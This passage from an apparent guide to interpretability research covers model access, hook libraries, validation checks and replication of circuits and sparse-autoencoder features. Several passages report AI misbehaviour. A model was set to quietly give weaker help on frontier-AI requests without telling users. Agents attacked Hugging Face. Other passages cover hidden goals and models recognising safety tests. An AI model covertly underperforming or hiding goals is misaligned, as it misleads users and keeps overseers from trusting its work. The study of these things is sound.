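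By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had gone further, announcing that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would now choose a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method first, and develop something more elaborate only if that failed. Its leading example was Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, where no method, including sparse autoencoders, beat a steering direction from a single pair of prompts. The team still valued sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model planning ahead or pursuing a hidden goal.

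Success on a task may be the wrong standard for research that aims at understanding. Important discoveries often have no use that anyone could have named beforehand, and researchers who must name one will avoid some of the deepest questions. The DeepMind team answers that a task can itself test understanding, and cites an experiment in which some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to find it without knowing what it was. This answer is good when someone already knows what there is to find, but weaker for open-ended exploration. The team allows such exploration but tries to limit it to about two weeks before looking for a task to check the result.

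### Concepts that an autoencoder cannot isolate

An autoencoder's design, like its training data, limits what it can find. Hindupur and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each common design has a built-in assumption about how a model arranges its concepts, and that it tends to miss concepts arranged differently.

A small example shows how. Suppose an activation is a single number, and three concepts sit at −1, 0 and 1. In the simplest design, a feature's strength is

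f(x) = max(0, wx + b)

where training sets w and b. For the feature to respond to the middle concept, f(0) must be positive, so b must be positive. At the two outer concepts, wx + b equals b − w and b + w. These add up to 2b, which is also positive, so at least one of them must be positive as well. Any feature that responds to the middle concept therefore also responds to one of its neighbours. A feature based on distance, such as max(0, 0.5 − |x|), would pick out the middle concept alone.

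Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a flat boundary can more easily separate one concept from the rest, but it may still fail for some concepts. Another popular design, TopK, keeps the same number of features for every token. That works for a model whose concepts are about equally complex, but not if some concepts vary in two ways and others in thirty. Hindupur and colleagues built a design that accounts for both problems, and it recovered concepts that the usual designs had missed.

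This does not fully explain DeepMind's result. The dense probe was linear, so its boundary was flat, and it separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. The autoencoder had not learned a feature that matched this boundary. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent or the autoencoder failed to find one.

The effect is hard to notice when browsing a finished dictionary. The website lists the features that the autoencoder found, and a researcher looking for a project picks an interesting one. A concept that the autoencoder's design cannot isolate never appears on the list, so researchers choosing from the list won't pick it. Ten groups using the same dictionary will share this gap even if they work independently.

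### What the model's owner lets people publish

OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR's private version contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that nothing OpenAI removed was important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

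METR also acknowledges that a less formal pressure affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They stand by their conclusions, but a group that depends on a company's goodwill for future access has a reason to prefer questions the company is comfortable with.

Employers' influence on their own staff is harder to document, because a paper that a company blocks leaves no public trace. More than half of the interpretability papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample studied in-house models, so employers had a say over much of that work. The DeepMind case is evidence that companies do not always block unfavorable results. Its staff could publish a long account of how badly sparse dictionaries had done, even though Google had released a set of them, Gemma Scope.

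### Limits on AI help with research

Researchers also depend on closed models to write experiment code and read through results. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it disclosed in the system card that the model would deliberately give weaker help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

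Many AI researchers were furious. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics feared that the restrictions would stop academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Others, including Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, complained that they would slow AI development. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, Howard proposed that the lab with the best model stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have it.

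Anthropic dropped the secrecy a day after the release and apologised in a statement to WIRED, reported by Willison (2026). Its apps would now visibly hand flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and programmers using the commercial interface would see the reason for a refusal. According to the revised system card, the limits are meant to avoid speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. The limits target pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and chip design, and Anthropic expects them not to affect the vast majority of AI research.

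Interpretability is not among those targets, and there seems to be no published case of the limits blocking an interpretability study. The worry is still reasonable, because training feature dictionaries for a very large model requires code that spreads the model over many processors, and a classifier could mistake this for frontier training. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put catching every risky request ahead of precision in order to launch sooner. In the first days, Fable's filters reacted even to the question "What is protein?", though that was presumably the biology filter.

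The 0.03% figure is a share of all traffic, so the limits could affect a larger share of AI researchers' requests. If researchers sent 1% of Fable's requests, including all the flagged ones, the limits would affect 3% of their requests.

Visible limits mostly slow researchers down, since they can use another model or write the code by hand. The hidden limits could have changed what researchers believed. If an experiment failed because the assistant had quietly written worse code, the researcher might have blamed the idea and given it up.

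### The defence of small models

Much interpretability research uses small models, although many important questions concern frontier models. The argument for using small ones is that a science usually starts with systems simple enough to understand. Geneticists learned a great deal from peas and fruit flies before they could study human heredity in detail. Researchers can train a small network on a task whose correct procedure is already known, then check whether their tools recover it. Tools that work can then be tried on larger models.

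The history of sparse autoencoders partly supports this. Anthropic went from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet in less than a year, and Google DeepMind notes that the method did not break down when researchers applied it to frontier models. The small model was suitable for inventing the technique but not for testing its usefulness, because a one-layer model has no representation of harmful intent to detect. Researchers found the technique's weakness at this task only in a model capable enough to have one.

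Findings about particular circuits have carried over less well. At the end of 2024, two years after Wang and colleagues described their name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small, Tan still considered it the most interesting circuit found in a language model. He argued that if the methods worked well, researchers would already have mapped many such circuits in open models with 7 billion weights. This is one disappointed researcher's opinion, and it predates some of the discoveries that the DeepMind team credits to the field. But lack of access cannot explain why researchers had not mapped many circuits in those models, because the models were freely available.

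Researchers cannot study evaluation awareness in GPT-2 small, because the model cannot recognise a safety test. One compromise is to train the behaviour into an open model large enough to show it. The Google DeepMind team points to work by Hua and colleagues, who produced evaluation awareness in an open model by training it further on specially written documents. Anyone can then study the behaviour, knowing how it was produced. However, behaviour trained in deliberately may work differently inside the model from behaviour that emerged by itself.

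Groups that can pay for the hardware can also study large open models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Henry notes that Goodfire has begun to examine the model's neurons and that few others could afford to. Goodfire describes its results so far as preliminary.

### Telling access apart from taste and difficulty

When few people study a question, it may be because they lack access, because the question is too hard, or because it does not interest them. One way to tell is to look at researchers who already have access. If they answer the question quickly with simple tools, lack of access was probably what held everyone else back. Evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 fits this pattern, since Anthropic's staff made progress on it with a direction taken from two prompts. If researchers with access struggle too, the question is hard. The Google DeepMind team works at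 a company with its own frontier models and reports that most existing techniques work poorly on long reasoning and on agents in complex environments. By that measure, the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been hard to establish even with the model available.

Neither of the moves away from sparse autoencoders had much to do with access. Tan had the model weights and ready-made dictionaries, and he had trained under a leading researcher. He mainly blames his own lack of motivation, along with too little mentorship and the messiness of what he found inside models. DeepMind's team could train any dictionaries it wanted, and moved away because the results were poor.

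A change in access gives better evidence than a comparison between insiders and outsiders, who differ in many other ways. Suppose forty groups apply to study a closed model's internals, and the developer picks twenty by lottery. Before the lottery, 10% of the projects in each half concern evaluation awareness. A year later the share is 40% among the winners and 15% among the losers. The effect of access is the difference between the two changes:

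(40 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 25 percentage points

The five-point rise among groups that lost the lottery shows how much the topic would have grown anyway, through fashion or news. The lottery matters because a developer that chose the groups itself would probably favour those already working on topics it liked.

Applicants should also write down their questions before they learn the result, as METR did before its agreement with OpenAI, so that anyone can later see which questions were dropped. The experiment would still miss groups that never applied because they had long ago chosen topics they could study without asking for access.

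## Choosing between a shared library and one's own

A research group with access to a model's internals still needs code to read and change its activations, and can either use a shared library or write its own. Shared libraries have followed two main designs. TransformerLens rebuilt each model in a standard form, while NNsight, pyvene and baukit kept the model's original code and attached to it. TransformerLens switched to the second design in April 2026, but its older design still works, and much published work and teaching material depends on it.

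### Rebuilding each model in a standard form

Most open-weight language models run on code in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which uses different names for the same parts in different model families. The list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, so a script written for one fails on the other.

TransformerLens avoided this with a single general-purpose transformer called HookedTransformer. It loaded models such as GPT-2 and Llama by copying their weights into this shared code. Every model then had the same part names and hook points, which are places where a researcher's function can read or replace a value. Code for patching attention heads in one model would run on another with little more than a change of model name.

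HookedTransformer also simplified the weights as it loaded them. In GPT-2, each layer normalises the residual stream *x* before using it, by subtracting the mean μ, dividing by the spread σ, multiplying by learned numbers *g* and adding learned numbers *b*. The next step multiplies the result by a weight matrix *W* and adds a constant *c*:

W(g · (x − μ)/σ + b) + c = (Wg)(x − μ)/σ + (Wb + c)

The library can therefore store *Wg* and *Wb + c* and drop *g* and *b* without changing the output. Since the normalisation subtracts the mean anyway, the library can also remove the mean from whatever each layer writes to the stream. A stream of (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, −1, 0), and every later layer still computes the same result.

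These changes make it easier to work out which tokens a given head favours. But they also alter the model's activations, which matters when the group uses anything trained elsewhere. For example, a sparse autoencoder trained on streams like (3, 1, 2) may activate different features when it receives (1, −1, 0).

Rebuilding was also a lot of work. In *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026), Larson, the library's main maintainer since February of that year, describes adding new models as the library's biggest difficulty. Each new architecture needed its own implementation, any departure from the Hugging Face version could hide a bug, and support lagged behind the models people wanted to study.

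Mixture-of-experts models can also magnify small errors. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, and a rounding difference can change which ones it selects. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test on Mixtral, a model of this kind, at reduced numerical precision. The errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002, which is small, but a few tokens could still have had much larger errors. *Special Cases* suggests skipping the weight changes or using higher precision.

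### Wrapping the original code

TransformerLens 3.0 runs Hugging Face's own code and attaches hook points to it. Its TransformerBridge system uses a short adapter for each architecture to map the original part names to standard ones. The old weight changes are now off by default. The migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behaviour, and tells anyone whose analysis relied on the altered weights to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading.

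NNsight wraps any PyTorch model, including image models, and keeps the original names of the model's parts. Pyvene also works on PyTorch models, but the researcher describes the interventions in a configuration and the library carries them out. Baukit is a set of small helper functions for recording and editing activations on a local machine.

Wrapping keeps the model faithful to the original, but it exposes researchers to changes in the original code. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes one such change in Hugging Face's library. Llama and Qwen layers used to return a tuple, a container with the array of activations as its first item. From version 4.54, they returned the array itself, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

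The way such a bug works is easy to see in the usual line for setting a layer's output to zero:

```python
layer.output[0][:] = 0
```

If the layer returns a tuple, `output[0]` holds the activations for every sentence in the batch, but if it returns a plain array, `output[0]` holds only those for the first sentence. In the array case, a line that edits `output[0]` would change only one sentence in a batch of 32, so removing a layer would seem to weaken a behaviour by about 3% even if it actually destroyed it. A test on a single sentence would not reveal the problem, because the first sentence would be the whole batch.

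The same problem exists between versions of NNsight. The instructions for version 0.6.2 in NDIF's *nnsight* say that GPT-2's layers return tuples, and they use the line above. The instructions for 0.8.4 say that the layers return a plain array, and they leave out the `[0]`. Old example code can therefore run without an error but do something different.

| Library | Design | Latest version found, or date of first description |
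|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Wraps Hugging Face code; the older rebuilt models still run | 3.1.0 by May 2026, with more changes by September |
| NNsight | Wraps any PyTorch model | 0.8.4, November 23, 2026 |
| nnterp | Adds common part names to NNsight | Described in November 2025 |
| pyvene | Applies interventions listed in a configuration | Described in 2024 |
| baukit | Helper functions for PyTorch | Released in 2022 |

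The TransformerLens version number comes from a package index, depscope's *transformer-lens*, and the NNsight version number comes from the library's own release page, NDIF's *nnsight*. Anyone considering one of the other three should check when it was last released and whether it works with the current Hugging Face code.

### One patch in both styles

The patching experiment on "After John and Mary went to the store ..." shows how the two styles differ. Here the researcher patches the residual stream just before layer 6, at the second mention of a name. In TransformerLens 3, the researcher writes a function and attaches it to a named hook point:

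```python
_, clean = bridge.run_with_cache(clean_text)

def patch(value, hook):
    value[:, 10] = clean["blocks.6.hook_in"][:, 10]
    return value

patched = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    altered_text, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.6.hook_in", patch)])
```

In NNsight 0.8.4, the researcher writes the edit as if the value were already available:

```python
with model.trace(clean_text):
    clean = model.transformer.h[5].output.save()

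with model.trace(altered_text):
    model.transformer.h[5].output[:, 9] = clean[:, 9]
    patched = model.output.logits.save()
```

Layer 5's output is layer 6's input, so both versions change the same place in the network. Adapting the TransformerLens version to Llama would take few changes, while the NNsight version would have to use Llama's own names for the model's parts.

The token positions also differ, because TransformerLens adds a marker at the start of the text by default and NNsight leaves GPT-2's text as it is. The name is at position 10 in TransformerLens and position 9 in NNsight. A researcher who copied position 10 into the NNsight version would patch the word "gave" and might conclude that the name does not matter. Even with the right positions, the two versions would give somewhat different scores, because the model reads an extra token in the TransformerLens version.

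### Common names and automatic tests

Dumas wrote nnterp to combine NNsight's use of the original model code with TransformerLens's common names. In nnterp, `model.layers_output[5]` is the output of layer 5 in GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and other families, and it is always a plain array, whatever the underlying code returns. Dumas reports that this works for more than 50 model variants. The original names still work, so researchers can use ordinary NNsight code for anything nnterp leaves out.

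Each time someone loads a model, nnterp runs four tests. It checks that:

- the outputs have the expected shapes
- each set of attention probabilities adds up to 1, if the researcher has asked for them
- an intervention actually changes the output
- skipping layers does not let later computation affect earlier steps

According to Dumas, these tests caught the tuple problem on the day it appeared. They are sanity checks, and Dumas warns that they can miss subtler bugs. For example, an intervention at the wrong layer would still change the output and so pass the third test.

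Access to attention probabilities is the part of nnterp most likely to break. Fast attention code never stores them, so nnterp has to switch to a slower method and read an intermediate variable by name. If Hugging Face renames that variable, nnterp can no longer read the probabilities.

### Testing that a model still matches the original

TransformerLens now tests its adapters against the Hugging Face models, but the number of supported models has grown faster than the testing. The library supported 48 architectures at the April release and more than 140 by September. For some of the largest models, the maintainers could test only a tiny model of the same design because the real one did not fit on their machines. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* lists each model's status and the date of its last check, which are worth checking before choosing a model.

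The notes in the TransformerLens repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, describe several faults in the library's compatibility mode. With the code-writing model StarCoder2, the mode silently misarranged some constants, which shifted log-probabilities by up to 0.032, or about 3% of a token's probability. After the repair, the log-probabilities differed by only about 0.0000005. The automatic checks had missed the fault because the only ones that used compatibility mode also needed the old rebuilt model for comparison, which the maintainers had left out of their test runs. With Google's VaultGemma, the mode shifted logits by 9.6 even with every weight change turned off, and the maintainers excluded the test that showed this until they could fix the cause.

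A group can check its own model in an afternoon:

1. **Use identical tokens.** Give both versions the same list of token numbers, not the same text, so that a start marker can't cause a difference.
2. **Compare log-probabilities at 32-bit precision.** Raw logits can differ by a constant without affecting any prediction. The repaired TransformerLens adapters differ from the originals by around a millionth, so a difference of a hundredth needs an explanation.
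3. **Compare the residual stream after each layer,** with all weight changes off. The first layer that disagrees shows where to look for the fault.
4. **Repeat with the study's own settings and prompts.** Lower precision adds error. In a mixture-of-experts model, it also helps to count how many tokens go to different experts.
5. **Make the same large edit in both versions, on a batch of several sentences,** and compare the effect on each sentence. Two models can agree perfectly in ordinary runs while an edit in one of them misses most of the batch.

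Staying on HookedTransformer to match older results is also risky. As of June 2026, TransformerLens' *Contributing* warned that the maintainers had suspended its acceptance tests because the tests were interfering with one another, so changes to its internals were going in "essentially untested at the acceptance level". A group that needs the old code should install the exact version used for the earlier result and not update it during the study.

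### How little the speed differs

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries at activation patching on 32 sentences from the indirect object test, using a machine with four Nvidia H100 processors. The table shows the times in seconds.

| Library | Loading GPT-2 XL | Loading Llama-3.1-8B | Patching GPT-2 XL | Patching Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.352 |
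| pyvene | 3.1 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.332 |
| NNsight | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.335 |

On Llama, all four libraries took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds per patched run. A sweep over Llama's 32 layers and 17 token positions needs 544 patched runs, which would take about three minutes in any of them. The fastest library would save about 11 seconds over the slowest. TransformerLens was nearly three times as slow on GPT-2 XL, but the gap was only an eighth of a second per batch.

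TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load Llama, compared with 4.5 to 6 for the others, probably because it was converting the weights to its standard form. Someone who restarts a notebook twenty times a day would wait about five extra minutes, which is annoying. These timings predate TransformerLens 3.0, which should load faster because it no longer converts weights by default. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built one of the four libraries, but they fairly conclude that people running models on their own machines should choose mainly by features and ease of use.

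### How many users can share one loaded model

For a large model, the hardware matters far more than a few seconds of loading time. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they need at least eleven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) estimates that models above about 100 billion weights are out of most academics' reach in practice. Ten groups that each loaded the 405B model would need at least 110 such processors in total. If they shared one copy, they would need eleven, though they might have to wait their turn.

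For groups to share a copy of a model safely, each group's edits must affect only its own runs. NNsight originally kept edits separate with the *intervention graph*. A neural network's run can be drawn as a graph of operations that take in values and produce new ones. The researcher's edit is a second, smaller graph, connected to the first by *getters*, which carry values from the model into the researcher's calculation, and *setters*, which carry results back into the model. In the patching example, a getter takes the stream after layer 5 in the clean run, and a setter puts it into layer 6 in the altered run.

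The combined graph must not contain a loop. Within one run, a researcher cannot read layer 8 and use the result to change layer 3, because layer 8's value depends on layer 3.

NNsight builds this graph on the researcher's computer and saves it as a text file. If the researcher sets `remote=True`, NNsight sends the file to NDIF, the shared hosting service. NDIF, which already has the model in memory, runs it with the edits and returns only the values the researcher marked with `.save()`. The edits don't change the stored model for other users. Access still depends on the model's developer, since a user needs permission to download the model's description from Hugging Face. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models could offer the same kind of interface.

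NNsight has since changed how it runs the researcher's code. By version 0.6.2, the code ran in a separate thread that paused at each requested value until the model produced it. The researcher must therefore request layers in the order the model runs them. Requesting layer 5 and then layer 2 gives an error, because layer 2 has already finished.

### Renting a machine, Petals and Garcon

A group that rents time on a computing cluster gets a machine to itself and can install any software and any model, but it has to load the model every time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared this with NDIF on Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion weights. Loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size on the rented machine and was negligible on NDIF. Sending experiments to NDIF over the network added a roughly constant delay, and patching was faster on NDIF for models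 with 3 billion weights or more. For smaller models, a local machine is quicker and simpler.

Petals spreads a large model over many volunteers' computers, each holding some of the layers. To intervene, a researcher receives the activations at a chosen layer, edits them on their own computer and sends them back, so their code stays private. In a test with one server and a connection of about 60 megabytes a second, Petals and NDIF took about the same time for ordinary runs, and NDIF was much faster for patching. NDIF's developers ran the test, but the difference in patching speed follows from the design, since only Petals has to send the activations to the researcher and back.

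Garcon, the internal system Anthropic built in 2021, lets its researchers attach any code to a large model on a remote cluster. Because one person's code could interfere with another's run, each user needs a separate copy of the model. This could be sensible for an AI company with plenty of processors and a few dozen researchers, but a university consortium would quickly run out of hardware.

### The European pilot

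A group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany used NDIF's public code to set up a European version, eDIF. In a pilot from May 12 to June 25, 2025, 16 researchers from seven countries used it for free (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025, *eDIF*). It ran on eight Nvidia A6000 processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each. A 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 took up five of them, an 8-billion-weight version two, and GPT-2 small the last one.

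The system could not place two models on the same processor, so GPT-2 small, which needs about half a gigabyte for its weights, left nearly all of its processor's memory unused. Models that were spread over several processors sometimes crashed when an experiment tried to read shared weights. Use still grew during the pilot, reaching more than 700 requests on one day in late June.

Users gave the service 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use. About half estimated that it saved them 10–30% of their time, another third estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. Those shares are consistent with only six respondents, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback. The users had also applied to take part because they needed the hardware, and they said they preferred NNsight to TransformerLens mainly because of remote execution. Their preference is therefore weak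 evidence of what researchers who can run their models locally would choose.

Remote hosting suits patching much better than it suits collecting activations to train a sparse autoencoder at home. Downloading activations from a remote server took up to 30 minutes. A 70-billion-weight Llama model has 80 layers, each with a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, so saving the stream at every layer produces 1.3 megabytes per token at two bytes per number. For 100,000 tokens, that is 131 gigabytes, which would take 36 minutes to download at 60 megabytes a second. If the server calculates the logit difference and returns only that, the download is a few bytes per sentence.

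### Making the choice

For most groups, the decisions go in this order:

1. **Write down the model and the internal value the question needs** before looking at any library's list of supported models.
2. **Decide where to run it.** A model of up to about 10 billion weights usually fits on one good processor. For a larger one, compare the price of renting with what NDIF or a similar service already hosts. Above 100 billion, a shared service may be the only affordable option.
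3. **Pick the library that reaches that value with the least new code.** TransformerLens suits work on attention heads and newcomers, who can use its large stock of tutorials. NNsight suits remote work and models that are not language models. Nnterp suits a study that runs the same experiment on several families.
4. **Test the match with the original model** before producing any results.
5. **Fix the versions** of the library and of Hugging Face's code, and record them with the precision, the weight settings and whether the text had a start marker.
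6. **Write new code only for what is missing.** A few lines of plain PyTorch or a new adapter will often be enough.

A group using a shared library can gradually change its study to fit what the library supports. It may switch to an older model because that model has better support, or measure a whole layer when its hypothesis concerns something smaller. In 2025, for example, nnterp gave no standard access to a mixture-of-experts router's scores, so a student using only its standard names might study the experts' combined output and never ask why the router selected those experts. Similarly, TransformerLens in its standard form splits activations by attention head for GPT-2 but not for Laguna, a code-writing model from Poolside whose number of heads varies by layer. A group that would otherwise drop a question about individual heads for this reason should write the missing code.

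Writing a whole library makes sense when the model does not run on PyTorch or Hugging Face code, when it runs inside a company's private serving system, or when many people will repeat an operation that no existing library supports. It rarely makes sense for a single study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example intervention on three Llama neurons that takes six lines in plain PyTorch and three in NNsight. A few dozen such lines are easier to check than a new framework.

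AI coding agents have made library code much easier to write. TransformerLens' maintainers added dozens of adapters in 2026 with Claude Fable 5 as a listed co-author, and both TransformerLens and NNsight now supply instructions for agents. The faults in compatibility mode show that testing and upkeep have not become easier to the same degree. A group that builds its own library should name someone to rerun the tests whenever the underlying code changes, even after the student who wrote the library has left.

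## Checking whether a finding survives a change of tool

Even when a group's library matches the original model, its finding can reflect the tools more than the model. The group can check for this by repeating the work while changing one thing at a time: the library, the method, the model, and whether the model has been trained.

| Change | Keep the same | A sound finding should give | A failure suggests |
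|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Weights, tokens and edit | The same numbers, apart from rounding | A software fault or a different default setting |
| Method | Model, prompts and claim | The same components or features, perhaps with different scores | The answer depends on how the group tested it, or several answers fit |
| Model | Task and method | The same procedure, probably in different layers and heads | The finding, or the method, works on one model only |
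| Randomised weights | Method, prompts and architecture | A much weaker result | The method produces such results without any learned mechanism |

The group should decide what counts as agreement before it runs anything, because people who want two results to agree can find similarities between almost any pair. The randomised control often takes the least effort, so the group can reasonably run it first.

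### A second library

If two libraries give different numbers for the same edit, the finding may still be true, but the group has to find out why the numbers differ before it knows which one to believe.

The check also has to compare numbers as well as conclusions. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI system that checks interpretability studies by rerunning them. One report it checked described a circuit for predicting acronyms and gave it a score of 0.66. The rerun found an overlapping circuit but a score of 0.72. The discrepancy appeared in all three evaluation runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The original scoring probably had a problem, which a comparison of the circuits alone would have missed.

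Other reruns crashed because packages were missing or because the code expected activations of a different shape. A crash leaves the finding as uncertain as it was before, so it is not a failed replication.

### What agreement between two tools is worth

Suppose each of two tools gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a head matters to a task, 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. But two libraries that call the same faulty function will tend to go wrong together. With an error rate p and a correlation ρ between the errors,

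share of cases where both are wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

For p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, that is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| They disagree | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 5.9% | 14.3% |

An answer the correlated pair agrees on is more than twice as likely to be wrong as one the other pair agrees on. The correlated pair still looks more reliable, because it agrees in 84% of cases instead of 68%.

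Adding a third tool with the same weakness barely helps. Suppose the tools' errors are correlated because all the tools rely on one shared component in half of the cases, while they err independently in the other half. All three are wrong in 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 10.4% of cases, compared with 0.8% for three independent tools.

NNsight is a poor check on nnterp, because Dumas built nnterp on top of it. Comparing TransformerLens 3 with NNsight would not expose a fault in the Hugging Face code that both run. TransformerLens's older rebuilt models are a more independent check, though they are less well tested.

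A group can estimate the correlation between two tools' errors by running both on cases with known answers. If each tool is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, and both are wrong in 12 of the same cases, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5.

### A second method

Wang and colleagues tested their name-picking circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average taken from similar sentences that used three different names. The circuit still recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, which seems like strong evidence that the heads in the circuit do most of the computation for this task.

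Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit and varied the test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace connections between components instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Use values from one altered sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Replace activations at every token position, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
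| Average over more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Substantially higher |

The version that best represents Wang and colleagues' hypothesis replaces connections at specific positions. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Wang and colleagues might have included different connections if they had seen this score.

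Even the order of the arithmetic can change a circuit's faithfulness score. If the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Both calculations are valid, so readers need to know which one produced a paper's faithfulness score.

Results for individual sentences also varied widely around the averages. On some sentences the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference, presumably because the full model's own difference was close to zero. Miller and colleagues surveyed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same test, so their percentages are not comparable.

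The choice of test can even change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers whose weights were compiled from a short program, so the true procedure is known. One of these models computes what share of the characters so far are the letter "x". One of its connections carries only information about each token's position. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information and breaks the model, but replacing its value with one from another input does no harm, because the positions are the same in both inputs.

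An earlier study counted the connection as part of the true circuit but used search algorithms based on replacement, so the algorithms seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues judged the algorithms by the circuit that replacement requires, all three recovered it perfectly. A group should therefore say whether its claim covers the machinery that stays the same across its prompts, and choose a test to match.

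Two methods can also disagree because the model computes the same thing twice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, in which an input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. One group could publish the first and another the second without either making an error. Setting A to 0 reveals the second route, because the output still equals X. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, since both have one component.

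### Training the dictionary again

The mildest change to a sparse autoencoder is to retrain it from a different random seed, the number that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, keeping the model, the data and the data's order the same.

Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it responds, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means an identical direction and 0 an unrelated one.

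Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared only 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of features still appeared in only one dictionary. An older autoencoder design gave more stable features than the popular TopK design.

Features found in only one dictionary often had convincing labels. One seemed to respond to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this label predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that a feature will appear in another dictionary.

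DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection had started from the same random seed. Two autoencoders from that collection are therefore less independent than they look, so finding the same feature in both is not a full replication.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of about 16,000 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42%, because the model and dictionary size were different and the matching rule used only the decoder directions.

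Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The stable features contributed most to the reconstruction. Removing unstable ones made it only slightly worse, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation.

The unstable features also lay in much the same region of activation space in every run. Different runs seem to divide that region along different axes. If a feature fails to reappear, that is strong evidence against the claim that the model has one feature for some concept, but weaker evidence against the claim that the region contains information about the concept. A group whose paper depends on three features could train several dictionaries and report how often each feature reappeared.

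### A second model

A check on a second model should look for the same procedure, such as finding the names and discarding the repeated one, because head 9 of layer 9 need not do the same job in both models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats a study of how models handle facts and counterfactuals, using the original two models and adding Llama 3.1 8B. It uses the same library as the original study, TransformerLens, so a fault in that library could affect all three sets of results.

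The method itself may fail on the new model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, built partly to compare ways of finding circuits. The benchmark keeps a circuit's components running normally, patches values from an altered input into everything else, and measures the share recovered on the same scale as in activation patching, where 1 means that the circuit behaves like the full model. It repeats this for circuits of many sizes and reports the average distance from 1, so lower is better. The table shows results for the name-picking task, including those of two methods that outside teams entered in a 2025 competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

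| Way of choosing the circuit | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 |
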